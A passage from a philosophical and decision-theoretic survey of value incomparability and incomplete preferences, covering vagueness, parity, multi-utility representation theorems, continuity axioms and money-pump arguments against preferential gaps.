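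On this reading, "neither is better" is true on one sharpening and false on the rest, while "M⁺ is not better than L" is true on some sharpenings and false on others. Neither statement is definitely false, so each can seem acceptable by itself. But no sharpening makes both true, so their conjunction is definitely false. It is also definitely true that L is better, M is better, or they are equal, although none of the three is definitely true.

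Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, support this diagnosis by looking at how philosophers word the argument. Few say outright that neither option is better. Instead they hedge, as people do about borderline cases. Parfit wrote that there are "no precise truths" about which of two very different pains is worse, and Chang supposes only that we "rationally judge" neither career to be better.

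Even if "better" is vague, some options might also be truly incomparable. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, constructed a formal model that has room for both. Broome therefore needs a reason to think that vagueness is all there is. He originally gave one in the form of a "collapsing principle":

If X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X.

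The argument that this would exclude incomparability uses a series of musical careers in order of pay. The worst paid are definitely worse than L and the best paid are definitely better. Suppose that the careers in the middle are incomparable with L. Because "better" is vague, this middle zone has no sharp upper edge. Just above it are careers that L is definitely not better than, but it is unclear whether they are better than L. By the collapsing principle, they are definitely better than L, which contradicts the assumption that this is unclear. So there can be no zone of careers incomparable with L.

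The collapsing principle has counterexamples, including one in Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* (2014). Suppose a traveller thinks any large country is a better holiday destination than any country that is not large, and cares about nothing else. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is therefore definitely not better than France, while it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle implies that France is definitely better, but that would be true only if France were definitely large.

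Broome accepts this counterexample but suspects that the principle holds in ordinary cases. He now relies more on two other arguments. First, as the pay of the musical career rises through the disputed zone, the career seems to come closer to being better than L. Vagueness explains this, because the career is better than L on more and more sharpenings. If every career in the zone were simply incomparable with L, it is unclear in what sense one could be closer than another. Second, he argues that vagueness best explains what goes wrong when a person's sequence of choices leaves her worse off. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* (2017) also argues that unranked options are borderline cases, but without using the collapsing principle.

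Chang objects, in the same volume as Broome's chapter, that stipulation can settle borderline cases but not hard choices. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and there is nothing more to find out. If we stipulate that a career in investment banking is better than one in interior design, the person choosing between them has learned nothing about which is better. Chang concludes that the difficulty of a hard choice does not come from vagueness, whether in words or in the world.

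Dorr and colleagues reply that "good career" is certainly vague, since nobody can say at what salary a poor career becomes a good one. Yet they add that disagreements about which careers are good are no less substantive than disagreements about which of two careers is better. This reply seems right. We care about the borderline cases of evaluative words more than those of "bald", which would explain why settling the question by decree leaves us dissatisfied even if the question is vague.

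### Incomparability or a fourth relation

Raz accepts the small-improvement argument and concludes that the two careers are incomparable. He also turns the argument into a test, by which two options are incomparable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other.

Raz also has a reason to believe in incomparability that does not depend on small improvements. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz's explanation is that only people who believe companionship and money are incomparable are capable of companionship. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because it implies that anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that Raz's account makes incomparability relative to the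 social conventions in which a person takes part.

Her main disagreement with Raz is about what follows from the small-improvement argument. It establishes at most that two options are unranked. They are incomparable only if being better, being worse and being equally good are the only ways in which they can compare, and Chang thinks that there is a fourth, which she calls parity. Griffin and Parfit had earlier proposed a similar relation, "rough equality". Chang's "chaining argument" for parity compares Mozart and Michelangelo in creativity:

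1. Neither artist is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative.
2. Imagine a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the one before. The last is so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative.
3. Mozart is therefore comparable with the last sculptor.
4. If two very different items are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable.
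5. Mozart is therefore comparable with the last sculptor but one, and so on, all the way back to Michelangelo.
6. Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, but none of the three usual relations holds between them, so some other relation must.

Step 4 is the weak point. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, points out that the argument may be a version of the paradox of the heap. Adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a collection that isn't a heap into one, yet adding enough grains does. If "comparable" is vague, many small changes could likewise lead from comparable artists to incomparable ones, although no single change seems to make the difference. Chang argues that "comparable" is not vague, but Elson argues that her defence fails. Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, adds that step 4 may beg the question, since anyone who already believes that Mozart and Michelangelo are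 incomparable must think that comparability ends somewhere along the series.

Chang thinks that only a positive relation between two options can justify a choice between them. On her view, a person may rationally take either of the two careers if they are on a par, but cannot rationally justify taking one over the other if they are incomparable. Raz holds that a person can have good reason to take either of two incomparable options, and Amartya Sen's rule of "maximization" requires only that no available option be better than the one chosen. For someone who follows Sen's rule, it makes no practical difference whether the careers are on a par or incomparable.

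### The case that everything is comparable

Dorr and colleagues argue that any two options can be ranked, because the logic of comparative words requires it. Their principle, Comparability, applies to any adjective F that has degrees. If two things can each be compared with something in how F they are, then one of them must be at least as F as the other. The principle covers "good" as well as "funny", "healthy" and "tidy", which all combine several considerations.

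They begin with inferences that nearly everyone accepts, such as "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's". If neither paper were at least as good as the other, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. But this form of inference sounds valid for any comparative, even one with an invented adjective. It doesn't sound valid for relations that leave some pairs unrelated. Nobody would infer from "my carburettor is not part of your computer" that the computer is part of the carburettor.

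An opponent could reply that "as good as" presupposes that the papers are comparable, just as "Taylor's Ferrari is outside" presupposes that Taylor has a Ferrari. The inference would then be safe whenever the phrase was appropriate. Dorr and colleagues test this with the sentence "Even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, she will only get an A−". A person can say this without assuming anything about how the papers compare, even if one is better written and the other more accurate, whereas someone who says "Even if Taylor's Ferrari is outside" does assume that Taylor has a Ferrari.

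Their other main argument uses what they call Strong Monotonicity, the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not. Suppose a musical career pays so badly that it is not good, and its pay rises by $10 at a time until it is. At some point, a $10 raise must turn a career M that is not good into a career M⁺ that is. If small improvements work as Raz and Chang suppose, there should be a legal career L that is unranked with both. But L is either good, and so better than M, or not good, and so worse than M⁺. So no legal career can be unranked with both.

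Someone who believes in unranked options could say that unranked pairs occur everywhere except across the boundary between good careers and the rest. This is arbitrary, because the trade-offs between law and music look the same on either side of the boundary. It also leads to more boundaries, since a very good career is surely better than one that is not very good, and the same holds for "extremely good" and "among the best". Unranked pairs would then have to fit into ever narrower bands.

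Rejecting Strong Monotonicity is more promising, and Johan Gustafsson did so in 2020 because it conflicts with incomparability. Suppose that a good career is one better than some benchmark. If L is unranked with the benchmark, then L is not good. M⁺ may be slightly better than the benchmark, and therefore good, without being better than L. Carlson and Risberg's *In defense of value incomparability* (2025) also responds to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility of incomparable values. Dorr and colleagues think it is obvious that a good career is better than one that isn't good, and they think anyone who denies this should explain why it seems true.

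They suggest their own explanation, besides vagueness, for the appeal of small improvements: people often use "equally good" loosely. The chair of a hiring committee may say that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would be pedantic to object that one of them would then have had the better CV if she had taught one more class. If we judge L and M by this loose standard, neither is better. When we then compare M with M⁺, we switch to a finer standard, by which a $10 difference counts. Neither standard makes all three premises true.

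Dorr and colleagues can explain why the small-improvement argument seems convincing, which gives them an advantage over their opponents, who have found it harder to explain why Strong Monotonicity seems obvious. But ordinary speech is weaker evidence about value than they suggest. The benchmark account of "good" is coherent, and people who mostly compare similar things could easily form the habit of treating "not as good" as "worse". In a companion paper, *Consequences of Comparability* (2021), Dorr and colleagues derive further controversial conclusions from their principle and acknowledge that some readers will take these as reasons to reject it.

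### From gaps in value to gaps in preference

A gap in value is a fact about two options, whereas a preferential gap is a fact about a person, and either can occur without the other. A tenant who has never thought about two flats may have no preference between them, even though one is clearly better. A musician may strongly prefer playing the clarinet to practising law while believing that the two are unranked in value.

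Whether preferences ought to be incomplete therefore depends on how closely they should follow value. Under a strict principle, a person should prefer one option to another only if it is better, and be indifferent between them only if they are equally good. A permissive principle lets her have any preference, or none, as long as she does not prefer the worse option.

If the careers are incomparable or on a par, the strict principle requires a gap, meaning that the person neither prefers one career to the other nor is indifferent between them. Parity is a positive relation, but someone who judges the careers to be on a par does not judge either to be at least as good as the other, so her preferences are incomplete in the sense used here. The permissive principle allows a gap in both cases but does not require one.

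According to *Incommensurable Values*, Rabinowicz counts one option as better than another if rationality requires us to prefer it, and two options as on a par if rationality permits us to prefer either one. If law and music are on a par, one person may prefer law and another music, and both may have complete preferences.

If there is a hidden ranking, no one's preferences have to be incomplete. A person who knew the ranking and followed the strict principle would have no gaps in her preferences, and a person who did not know it could rely on her estimates.

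If it is vague which option is better, then on every sharpening L is better, M is better or they are equal, so the strict principle always requires a preference or indifference. A person with a gap in her preferences would definitely violate the principle, but it would be indefinite which attitude she should have instead. It seems more reasonable to require only that she prefer an option when it is definitely better. She could then adopt one sharpening and have complete preferences, or she could rank one option above another only when it is better on every sharpening, which leaves gaps. The second approach is the tenant's unanimity rule with sharpenings in place of rent and distance.

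Dorr and colleagues extend Comparability to verbs, as in "she likes broccoli at least as much as chocolate", so it might also apply to preferences directly. If A ≽ B means that a person wants A at least as much as B, then her preferences are complete over everything she wants to any degree, whatever the truth about value. If A ≽ B means that she regards A as at least as good as B, completeness does not follow. Even if it is a truth of logic that one of two careers is at least as good as the other, she can fail to judge that either is.

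## Representing incomplete preferences by sets of utility functions

A single utility function cannot fully represent incomplete preferences. Aumann still used one, but required only that it reflect the preferences an agent has, so it does not show which pairs of options the agent leaves unranked. Later writers used several functions and counted one option as at least as good as another only if every function assigns it at least as much utility.

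### Aumann's one-way utility

Aumann looked for a function u that assigns a number to each prize, values each lottery at its expected utility, and meets two conditions:

- If the agent strictly prefers p to q, then p has more expected utility than q.
- If she is indifferent between p and q, they have the same expected utility.

The converses need not hold. If p has more expected utility than q, she may prefer p, or she may have no preference between them. We can infer only that she does not prefer q and is not indifferent.

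Aumann could not simply delete completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's list of axioms. Their continuity axiom would give the cocoa drinker, who prefers tea to cocoa and cocoa to coffee, the exact break-even point that he may not have. Aumann therefore needed a weaker continuity axiom. Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, applies Aumann's main theorem using these four axioms:

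- Reflexivity: every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- Transitivity, as before.
- Independence, as before.
- Partial continuity: if the agent prefers every mixture of p and q to r, however small the chance of p, then she does not prefer r to q.

The last axiom excludes Pascal's wager, which Herzberg gives as an example of infinite utility. Suppose someone prefers a comfortable life to a miserable one, but prefers any gamble between salvation and the miserable life, however small the chance of salvation, to the comfortable life for certain. No finite utility for salvation can represent both preferences, because a small enough chance of salvation would make the gamble worth less than the comfortable life.

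For lotteries over finitely many prizes, the four axioms guarantee at least one utility function of Aumann's kind, and usually there are many. If coffee has value 0 and tea has value 1, the value of a lottery between them is its chance of tea. The drinker prefers cocoa to a 25% chance of tea, and he prefers a 75% chance of tea to cocoa. If he cannot rank cocoa against the lotteries in between, cocoa can have any value strictly between 0.25 and 0.75. A function that values cocoa at 0.5 ranks a 60% chance of tea above it, while one that values cocoa at 0.7 ranks the same lottery below it, and both fit his preferences equally well.

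Maximizing a one-way utility still gives a choice that fits the agent's preferences, because she prefers no other available lottery to the one with the highest expected utility. But this method does not identify every choice that fits her preferences, and a lottery's higher expected utility does not show whether she prefers it to another lottery or her preferences leave the two unranked.

In 1964 Aumann published a correction because Theorem B of his paper was false as stated. The issue is whether the method also works in reverse, meaning that any lottery the agent could reasonably choose has the highest expected utility under some one-way function. According to Evren (2012), *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, the original paper and its correction together show that this is true when the available lotteries are all the mixtures of some finite list.

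Partial continuity is too weak to guarantee this. Suppose an agent gives each lottery three scores, each an expected value. She prefers one lottery to another if it scores higher on all three, or if it scores higher on the first and the same on the other two. Otherwise, she has no preference between lotteries with different scores. If p scores higher than q on the first two and the same on the third, she does not prefer p to q, so she could reasonably choose q. But every one-way utility gives the first score positive weight and gives neither of the others negative weight, so all one-way utilities rank p above q.

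Aumann gave two ways to repair the theorem. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or if either of two stronger continuity axioms replaces the original one. Theorem C needed a matching correction. In 2019 Aumann published a further corrigendum, which the Econometric Society's *Online Comments* describes as correcting a minor error.

### Several functions that have to agree

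A multi-utility representation is a set of utility functions such that A ≽ B holds exactly when every function in the set ranks A at least as high as B. Because this condition is both necessary and sufficient, the set shows which pairs of options the agent ranks and which she doesn't. The tenant's unanimity rule is a representation of this kind, with one function for rent and another for the walk to work. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had something similar in mind when they wrote that dropping completeness would lead to "a many-dimensional concept of utility", but they did not develop it.

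Each function in the cocoa drinker's set still assigns 0 to coffee and 1 to tea, and the set contains one function for every value of cocoa from 0.25 to 0.75, inclusive. He weakly prefers a lottery to cocoa if its chance of tea is at least 0.75, the highest of these values.

| Chance of tea | If cocoa is worth 0.25 | If cocoa is worth 0.75 | The drinker | A single function with cocoa at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
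| 0.25 | Equal | Cocoa is better | Prefers cocoa | Cocoa is better |
| 0.5 | Lottery is better | Cocoa is better | Has a gap | Equal |
| 0.6 | Lottery is better | Cocoa is better | Has a gap | Lottery is better |
| 0.75 | Lottery is better | Equal | Prefers the lottery | Lottery is better |

The drinker prefers the 60% chance of tea to the 50% chance, since every utility function ranks it higher. But he prefers neither lottery to cocoa, nor cocoa to either lottery. This is a numerical example of the small-improvement argument. The chance of tea would have to rise from 50% to 75% before he preferred the lottery to cocoa.

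A single function with cocoa at 0.5 agrees with all of his actual preferences, so it is a one-way utility in Aumann's sense. But it misrepresents his gaps, as indifference at 0.5 and as a preference at 0.6. Giving cocoa another value would not fix this, because any single value represents one gap as indifference and all the others as preferences.

The set of functions is still an idealisation, because it replaces one sharp number with two. A drinker who will not name an exact break-even point might be just as unwilling to name the exact chances at which his gap begins and ends. But the set is more accurate than the single function, which misdescribes his preferences everywhere between 0.25 and 0.75.

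With a set of utility functions, an agent can also prefer a lottery to an option even though she prefers none of the lottery's outcomes to that option. Suppose one function values a career in law at 10, music at 0 and teaching at 4, while another values law at 0, music at 10 and teaching at 4. The two functions rank each pair of careers in opposite orders, so the agent has no preference between any two of them. But an even chance of law or music is worth 5 under both functions, so she prefers that lottery to teaching. Evren's theory allows this pattern, but a rival theory by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, which uses intervals of utility instead of sets of functions, excludes it.

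The functions may represent the members of a committee, the criteria that one person is trying to combine, or, if "better" is vague, the different ways of making it precise. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) interprets them as the functions that a single agent regards as plausible candidates for her own preferences. She is confident only about the comparisons on which they all agree.

### The theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok

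In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) proved that preferences over lotteries have a multi-utility representation under fairly general conditions. The prizes must form a compact metric space, which means that there is a distance between any two prizes and every infinite sequence of prizes has a subsequence that converges to a prize in the set. Any finite set qualifies, as does the set of all sums of money from $0 to $1,000, but the set of all sums of money without an upper limit does not.

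The theorem concerns weak preferences that are reflexive, transitive and closed, and that satisfy independence. Closedness is a continuity condition requiring that if the agent weakly prefers each lottery in one sequence to the matching lottery in another, and the sequences approach p and q respectively, then she weakly prefers p to q. Preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that p ≽ q exactly when p has at least as much expected utility as q under every function in U.

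With finitely many prizes, we can see why in five steps:

1. By independence, whether p ≽ q depends only on how the probabilities change between q and p. We can therefore speak of favourable changes, such as moving five percentage points from coffee to tea.
2. Scaling a favourable change up or down leaves it favourable, and so does combining it with another. Geometrically, the favourable changes form a cone.
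3. By continuity, the cone includes its own boundary.
4. For any change outside such a cone, some flat surface through the tip separates the two, with the whole cone on one side and the excluded change strictly on the other.
5. Each of these surfaces corresponds to a utility function that gives every favourable change a value of at least zero and gives the excluded change a negative value. Together, the functions approve all the favourable changes and no others.

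The drinker has three prizes, so his changes fill a plane and his favourable changes form a wedge in it. The wedge has two edges, one for cocoa at 0.25 and one for cocoa at 0.75. If his preferences were complete, the wedge would widen into a half-plane with a single straight edge, and one function would be enough. With four or more prizes, the cone of favourable changes can be round, in which case no finite set of functions can represent the preferences.

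The set U is not unique. For the drinker, the two functions with cocoa at 0.25 and 0.75 are enough, because every value in between is an average of the two, and a lottery that does at least as well as cocoa under both also does so under any average. We could also use all the values strictly between 0.25 and 0.75. A lottery with a 75% chance of tea still does better than cocoa under every function in this set, while one with a 74% chance does not.

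Leonetti (2022) explains the theorem's uniqueness clause in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*. Two sets U and V can represent the same preferences only if ⟨U⟩ = ⟨V⟩, where ⟨U⟩ is the set of all functions that we can obtain from the members of U by multiplying them by positive numbers, adding them together, adding constants and taking limits. If U contains a single function, ⟨U⟩ contains only the constant functions and versions of that function with any zero point and unit. This is the uniqueness that von Neumann and Morgenstern established for complete preferences.

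Not every function in U has to be a one-way utility. The function that assigns cocoa 0.75 gives it the same value as a 75% chance of tea, although the drinker prefers the lottery. Someone who followed that function alone might choose cocoa when the drinker would not. Leaving out both ends of the range removes the problem, but then the set no longer contains its limits, so it is not compact. Evren proves more generally that if a representation of Dubra and colleagues' kind is compact and contains only one-way utilities, then the preferences are either complete or contain no strict preference at all.

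### How far the theorem extends

Closedness is a strong condition when there are infinitely many prizes, so Dubra and colleagues asked whether a weaker one would suffice. The natural candidate is mixture continuity, which requires that if the agent prefers every mixture of p and q to r, however small the chance of p, then q is at least as good as r. Aumann's partial continuity requires only that she not prefer r to q, so she may have a preferential gap between them.

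McCarthy and colleagues found that the answer depends on the dimension of the set of lotteries, which is the number of independent directions in which the probabilities can change. The set of lotteries over four prizes has dimension three. If each lottery has finitely many possible prizes, drawn from an infinite list such as whole numbers of dollars, the dimension is infinite but countable. For the set of all lotteries over an infinite compact set of prizes, such as every amount from $0 to $1,000, the dimension is uncountable.

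Preferences that can be represented by a set of expected-utility functions must satisfy independence and mixture continuity. In countable dimension, these two conditions are also sufficient. In every set of uncountable dimension, some preferences satisfy both conditions but have no such representation. The proof fails at the fourth step above, because a cone in uncountable dimension can contain the endpoints of every line segment inside it and still lack some of its limits. No flat surface can separate the cone from a missing limit, so any function that assigns a non-negative value to every favourable change also assigns one to the missing limit, which the agent does not consider favourable.

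McCarthy and colleagues still obtain a representation in many of these larger cases by adding an axiom they call countable domination. Roughly, there must be a countable list of pairs, the first item in each at least as good as the second, such that every difference in value is at most a finite multiple of some difference on the list. Countable domination and mixture continuity are together sufficient for a representation, but countable domination is not necessary. They leave open whether closedness is sufficient in their general setting.

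Leonetti answers a second question from Dubra and colleagues, about lotteries that each have finitely many possible prizes. He assumes independence and a form of continuity based on sequences of lotteries. A representation always exists if the set of all prizes is finite or countable, but for every uncountable set of prizes, some preferences that satisfy these assumptions have no representation.

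These failures matter little for the choices that motivated Aumann. A person who can describe her prizes in words has at most countably many, and the lotteries on any list of options she could read have finitely many possible results. Recent applications are often finite-dimensional, and mixture continuity is enough in that setting. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026), for example, relies on the finite-dimensional theorem.

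In uncountable dimension, preferences can also have a multi-utility representation but no one-way utility. McCarthy and colleagues construct an example, in which every function in the set assigns equal value to some pair of options even though one is strictly preferred to the other. This cannot happen in countable dimension, because any preferences with a multi-utility representation also have one made up entirely of one-way utilities.

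Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, drop transitivity and continuity as well as completeness, and keep only reflexivity and independence. They represent preferences by a collection of groups of utility functions, where p ≽ q holds if every group has at least one member that ranks p at least as high as q. If we restore transitivity and continuity, each group can have a single member, which gives the representation of Dubra and colleagues. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, does not use lotteries. He starts from the changes between alternatives that an agent regards as improvements, and shows that when there are finitely many alternatives, the utility functions that respect all those improvements recover the agent's preferences exactly.

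### Gaps in tastes and gaps in beliefs

The gaps in the cocoa drinker's preferences come from his tastes. Another agent may know exactly how much she values each prize but have gaps in her preferences because she is unsure how likely she is to get each one. Bewley (1986) models such an agent with one utility function and a set of probability distributions. She strictly prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

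Suppose a bet pays $100 if a new drug passes its trial and nothing otherwise. An investor values money at its dollar amount and thinks the chance of success is from 0.3 to 0.6. The bet is worth $30 under her lowest probability and $60 under her highest. She prefers the bet to $20 for certain, and she prefers $70 for certain to the bet, but she has no preference between the bet and $45 for certain.

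Bewley's agents keep what they have when they cannot compare it with the alternative, so the investor buys the bet only for less than $30 and, if she already owns it, sells it only for more than $60. An investor with a single probability of 0.45 would buy at any price below $45 and sell at any price above it.

Sets of probabilities and sets of utilities produce gaps that look alike, but two kinds of comparison can distinguish them:

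- Use several prizes and tell the agent all the odds. Bewley's investor can now rank every pair of lotteries, because her set of probabilities no longer matters. The cocoa drinker's gaps remain.
- Use only two prizes, one clearly better than the other, and leave the odds unknown. An agent with one probability distribution and many utility functions can rank every pair of bets, because each function favours the bet with the greater chance of the better prize. Bewley's investor may still have gaps.

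The earlier experiment on shapes offered a single prize at unknown odds, and subjects were told the odds in part of the earlier experiment on dollar gambles.

An agent can be unsure about both probabilities and utilities. Nau (2006) distinguished representations with imprecise probabilities and a fixed utility function from those in which utilities are imprecise too. In the general case, we can represent the agent's preferences by a set of pairs, each with one probability distribution and one utility function. The set need not include every combination. A committee might have one member who is optimistic about the drug and dislikes risk, and another who is pessimistic and doesn't mind risk, but nobody who is both optimistic and indifferent to risk. The committee would then agree on more comparisons than if it had a member for every combination.

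### Continuity conditions that force completeness

Some combinations of continuity axioms rule out incomplete preferences altogether. David Schmeidler proved the first general result of this kind in 1971. It applies to any connected set of items, meaning one that we cannot divide into two separate open parts. The set of lotteries over some prizes is connected, because we can move from any lottery to any other through mixtures of the two.

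Schmeidler showed that a transitive and reflexive relation with at least one strict preference is complete if, for every item r, the items at least as good as r form a closed set and the items strictly better than r form an open set, with matching conditions for worse items. A closed set includes all of its boundary, and an open set includes none of it.

For the central step, suppose that an agent has a gap between v and w but prefers x to both. No item that is at least as good as both v and w can be exactly as good as v, because v would then be at least as good as w, and there would be no gap. For the same reason, none can be exactly as good as w. So the items at least as good as both are the same as the items strictly better than both. This set is closed by the first assumption and open by the second. It contains x but not v, which is impossible because the only closed and open parts of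 a connected set are the empty set and the whole set. A similar argument applies if the agent prefers both v and w to some third item.

Dubra (2010), in *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, proved a version for lotteries over finitely many prizes. He assumes transitivity, reflexivity, independence and at least one strict preference, and considers three further axioms:

- Herstein–Milnor continuity: for any p, q and r, the chances of p at which a mixture of p and q is at least as good as r form a closed set.
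- The Archimedean axiom: if p ≻ q, then for any r, the agent still prefers p to q after we replace p with some mixture of p and r that gives r a positive chance.
- Completeness.

Any two of these imply the third. The cocoa drinker shows how the first two conflict with a gap. As the chance of tea rises, he must at some point begin to prefer the lottery to cocoa. By Herstein–Milnor continuity, there is a lowest chance at which he weakly prefers the lottery. That chance is 0.75, and his preference there is strict. By the Archimedean axiom, he must still prefer the lottery if we replace a small enough part of it with coffee. But that would lower the chance of tea below 0.75, into the gap, where he does not prefer the lottery.

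McCarthy and Mikkola (2017), in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, extended Dubra's result to lotteries over any set of prizes. They also examined von Neumann and Morgenstern's weaker Archimedean axiom, which applies only when r is worse than q. Together with mixture continuity, this axiom allows some lotteries to be incomparable, but only if no third lottery is at least as good as both and none is at least as bad as both.

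A drinker could have such gaps if he compared two lotteries only when they gave the same chance of cocoa, and then preferred the one with the higher chance of tea, so that he never ranked cocoa against anything else. Most people with gaps are not like this. Someone torn between law and music, for example, can easily think of a career she would prefer to both and one she would like less than either.

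Anyone who defends gaps therefore has to give something up. McCarthy and Mikkola find the closed and open conditions about equally plausible in the abstract, and see their theorem as an impossibility result. They list several responses, including choosing whichever condition gives the more convenient representation, rejecting independence, and accepting the theorem as a new argument for completeness.

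This is a weak argument for completeness. The two conditions differ only at the exact edge of a gap: the drinker prefers the lottery at 0.75 if he keeps the closed condition, but only above 0.75 if he keeps the open one. No experiment could detect this difference, and Hara and colleagues describe continuity as an empirically untestable regularity condition. It would be strange if such a difference showed that he must also have a preference at 0.5.

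McCarthy and Mikkola's best reason for wanting both conditions is that each rules out infinitely small differences in value. But in the example, a tiny chance of coffee can remove the drinker's preference for the lottery even though the lottery was not better by an infinitely small amount. At 0.75, the lottery is better than cocoa by 0.5 under one function and equal to it under another. Adding a tiny chance of coffee makes it worse than cocoa under the second function, so the functions no longer agree. An agent who requires agreement should expect some of her preferences to be this fragile, even though all the differences in value are ordinary numbers.

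One can also keep both conditions by changing how strict and weak preference are related. Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni take strict preference as basic and give it the open condition, then define a weak preference that meets the closed one. The drinker can then regard the lottery at 0.75 as at least as good as cocoa, and not regard cocoa as at least as good as the lottery, without strictly preferring the lottery. This approach abandons the definition of strict preference that most of the theory starts from.

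Someone who thinks of gaps as disagreement among criteria does better to give up the open condition. Evren, who keeps it, represents strict preference by requiring that every function rank one option strictly higher. He accepts that an agent may fail to prefer an option that some functions rank higher and none ranks lower. If one of the tenant's functions considers only rent and another considers only the walk to work, she would not prefer flat b at $790 to the same flat at $800, because the second function ranks them equally. Evren's version avoids this result only if every function gives rent some weight. Under the closed condition, she can prefer the cheaper flat even if one function ignores rent.

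## Whether preferential gaps lead to bad choices

An agent with preferential gaps still has to choose, and she could follow either of two rules:

- Optimality: choose an option that is at least as good as every other option.
- Maximality: choose any option to which she prefers no other.

When preferences are complete, the two rules select the same options. When there are gaps, they can differ, as with the tenant's flats. While flat a is on the market, both rules select it. If someone else takes it, optimality selects nothing from b, c and d, because neither b nor c is at least as good as the other. Maximality, which Sen calls "maximization", excludes d and permits either b or c.

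Maximality always permits at least one option on a finite list. The tenant can start with any flat, move to one she prefers if there is one, and repeat. Transitivity prevents her from returning to a flat she has left, so she must eventually reach a flat with no preferred alternative. Maximality therefore seems the better rule for agents with gaps, but it can permit too much in a sequence of choices.

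### A money pump for gaps

Suppose the tenant has the right to rent flat b for $790 a month. Call this A, and call the same flat at $800 A⁻. Flat c, which costs $1,000 and is closer to work, is B. She prefers A to A⁻, but has a gap between B and each of them. A landlord who owns both flats tells her in advance that he will make two offers:

1. She can swap A for B. If she refuses, she keeps A and there are no more offers.
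2. If she accepted, she can now swap B for A⁻. If she refuses, she keeps B.

Maximality permits the swap to B, because she does not prefer A to B. It then permits the swap to A⁻, because she does not prefer B to A⁻. If she makes both swaps, she pays $800 for a flat she could have had for $790.

Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump, and Chang described this one in 1997. It works because a preferential gap can remain after a small change in one of the options, which is also the fact behind the small-improvement argument. If the tenant were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer B to A⁻ and refuse the second swap.

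In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. It is non-forcing if rationality permits every step but does not require all of them. The landlord's two offers are non-forcing, so the tenant is rationally permitted to lose but not required to. The tenant may well keep B, in which case the landlord has only exchanged one flat for another.

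### From a permitted loss to a required one

Gustafsson thinks that rationality should not even permit the loss, and uses this to construct a money pump that is forcing. The argument has four main premises:

- Unexploitability: a series of choices is irrational if the agent knowingly ends up paying for what she could have kept for free.
- Decomposition: if a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
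- Separability: whether a choice is rational depends on the options that are still open, and not on those the agent has passed up.
- Independence from future choices: whether a choice is rational now does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later, though it may depend on what she expects to choose.

Suppose that the tenant's gaps are rational and that she makes both swaps. Unexploitability and decomposition imply that one of the swaps is irrational. Separability rules out the swap from B to A⁻, because her only options at that point are B and A⁻, and she prefers neither to the other. So the irrational swap must be the one from A to B. Since its rationality cannot depend on what she does next, it is irrational even if she would go on to keep B.

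Under the resulting rule of precaution, the tenant must not give up A if that would leave her choosing between A⁻ and something she does not prefer to A⁻. The rule protects her from the two offers above but exposes her to a different series, in which the landlord makes up to four offers, each only if she has refused the one before. She keeps A if she refuses them all.

| Offer | Flat | What she should do, working back from the last offer |
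|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻: flat b at $800 | Accept, because refusing might leave her with A⁻⁻ and could not lead to anything she prefers to A⁻ |
| 2 | A⁻⁻: flat b at $810 | Either, because the choice is in effect between A⁻⁻ and B |
| 3 | B: flat c at $1,000 | Accept, because refusing might leave her with B⁻ and could not lead to anything she prefers to B |
| 4 | B⁻: flat c at $1,010 | Either, because she has a gap between B⁻ and A |

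So she accepts the first offer and pays $800, although she could have paid $790 by refusing four times. This money pump is forcing, because the rule of precaution requires her to accept. Gustafsson also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force such a loss in some possible situation, and concludes that rationality requires completeness. To cover every gap, the argument also needs a symmetry premise, which says that if a gap remains when one option is made slightly worse, it also remains under some slight worsening of the other. The tenant's gaps meet this condition.

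The rule of precaution forbids the tenant to swap A for B even if she is certain that she would then keep B. This is implausible, because she has no preference between A and B, so by her own standards the swap cannot harm her. Gustafsson acknowledges that this may seem puzzling, and suggests that the puzzlement comes from a doubt about separability. Perhaps it would be irrational for her to give up B later if she has already settled on keeping it.

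Rabinowicz has questioned decomposition instead. Suppose the tenant is undecided between two complete rankings, B ≻ A ≻ A⁻ and A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B. The swap to B makes sense on the first ranking and the swap to A⁻ on the second, but neither ranking justifies making both. The series would then be irrational even though neither swap is. Gustafsson replies that if no single choice is irrational, rationality never requires her to choose differently at any moment. This is a good reply as long as her reasons at each moment cannot depend on the past. If they can, she has a reason to refuse A⁻ when she holds B, so the argument depends mainly on separability.

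Gustafsson also concedes that this case is weaker than the one against cyclic preferences. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) notes that money pumps against gaps need more assumptions than the best money pumps against cycles.

### Planning ahead and remembering

Planning ahead is not enough to protect the tenant from the landlord's original two offers. She can see that swapping twice is worse than keeping A, so she might plan to swap once and keep B. But after the first swap, A is no longer available and nothing she can still have is better than A⁻, so if she makes a new plan at that point, it may include the second swap. She also cannot rely on predicting her later choice, because her preferences do not determine it.

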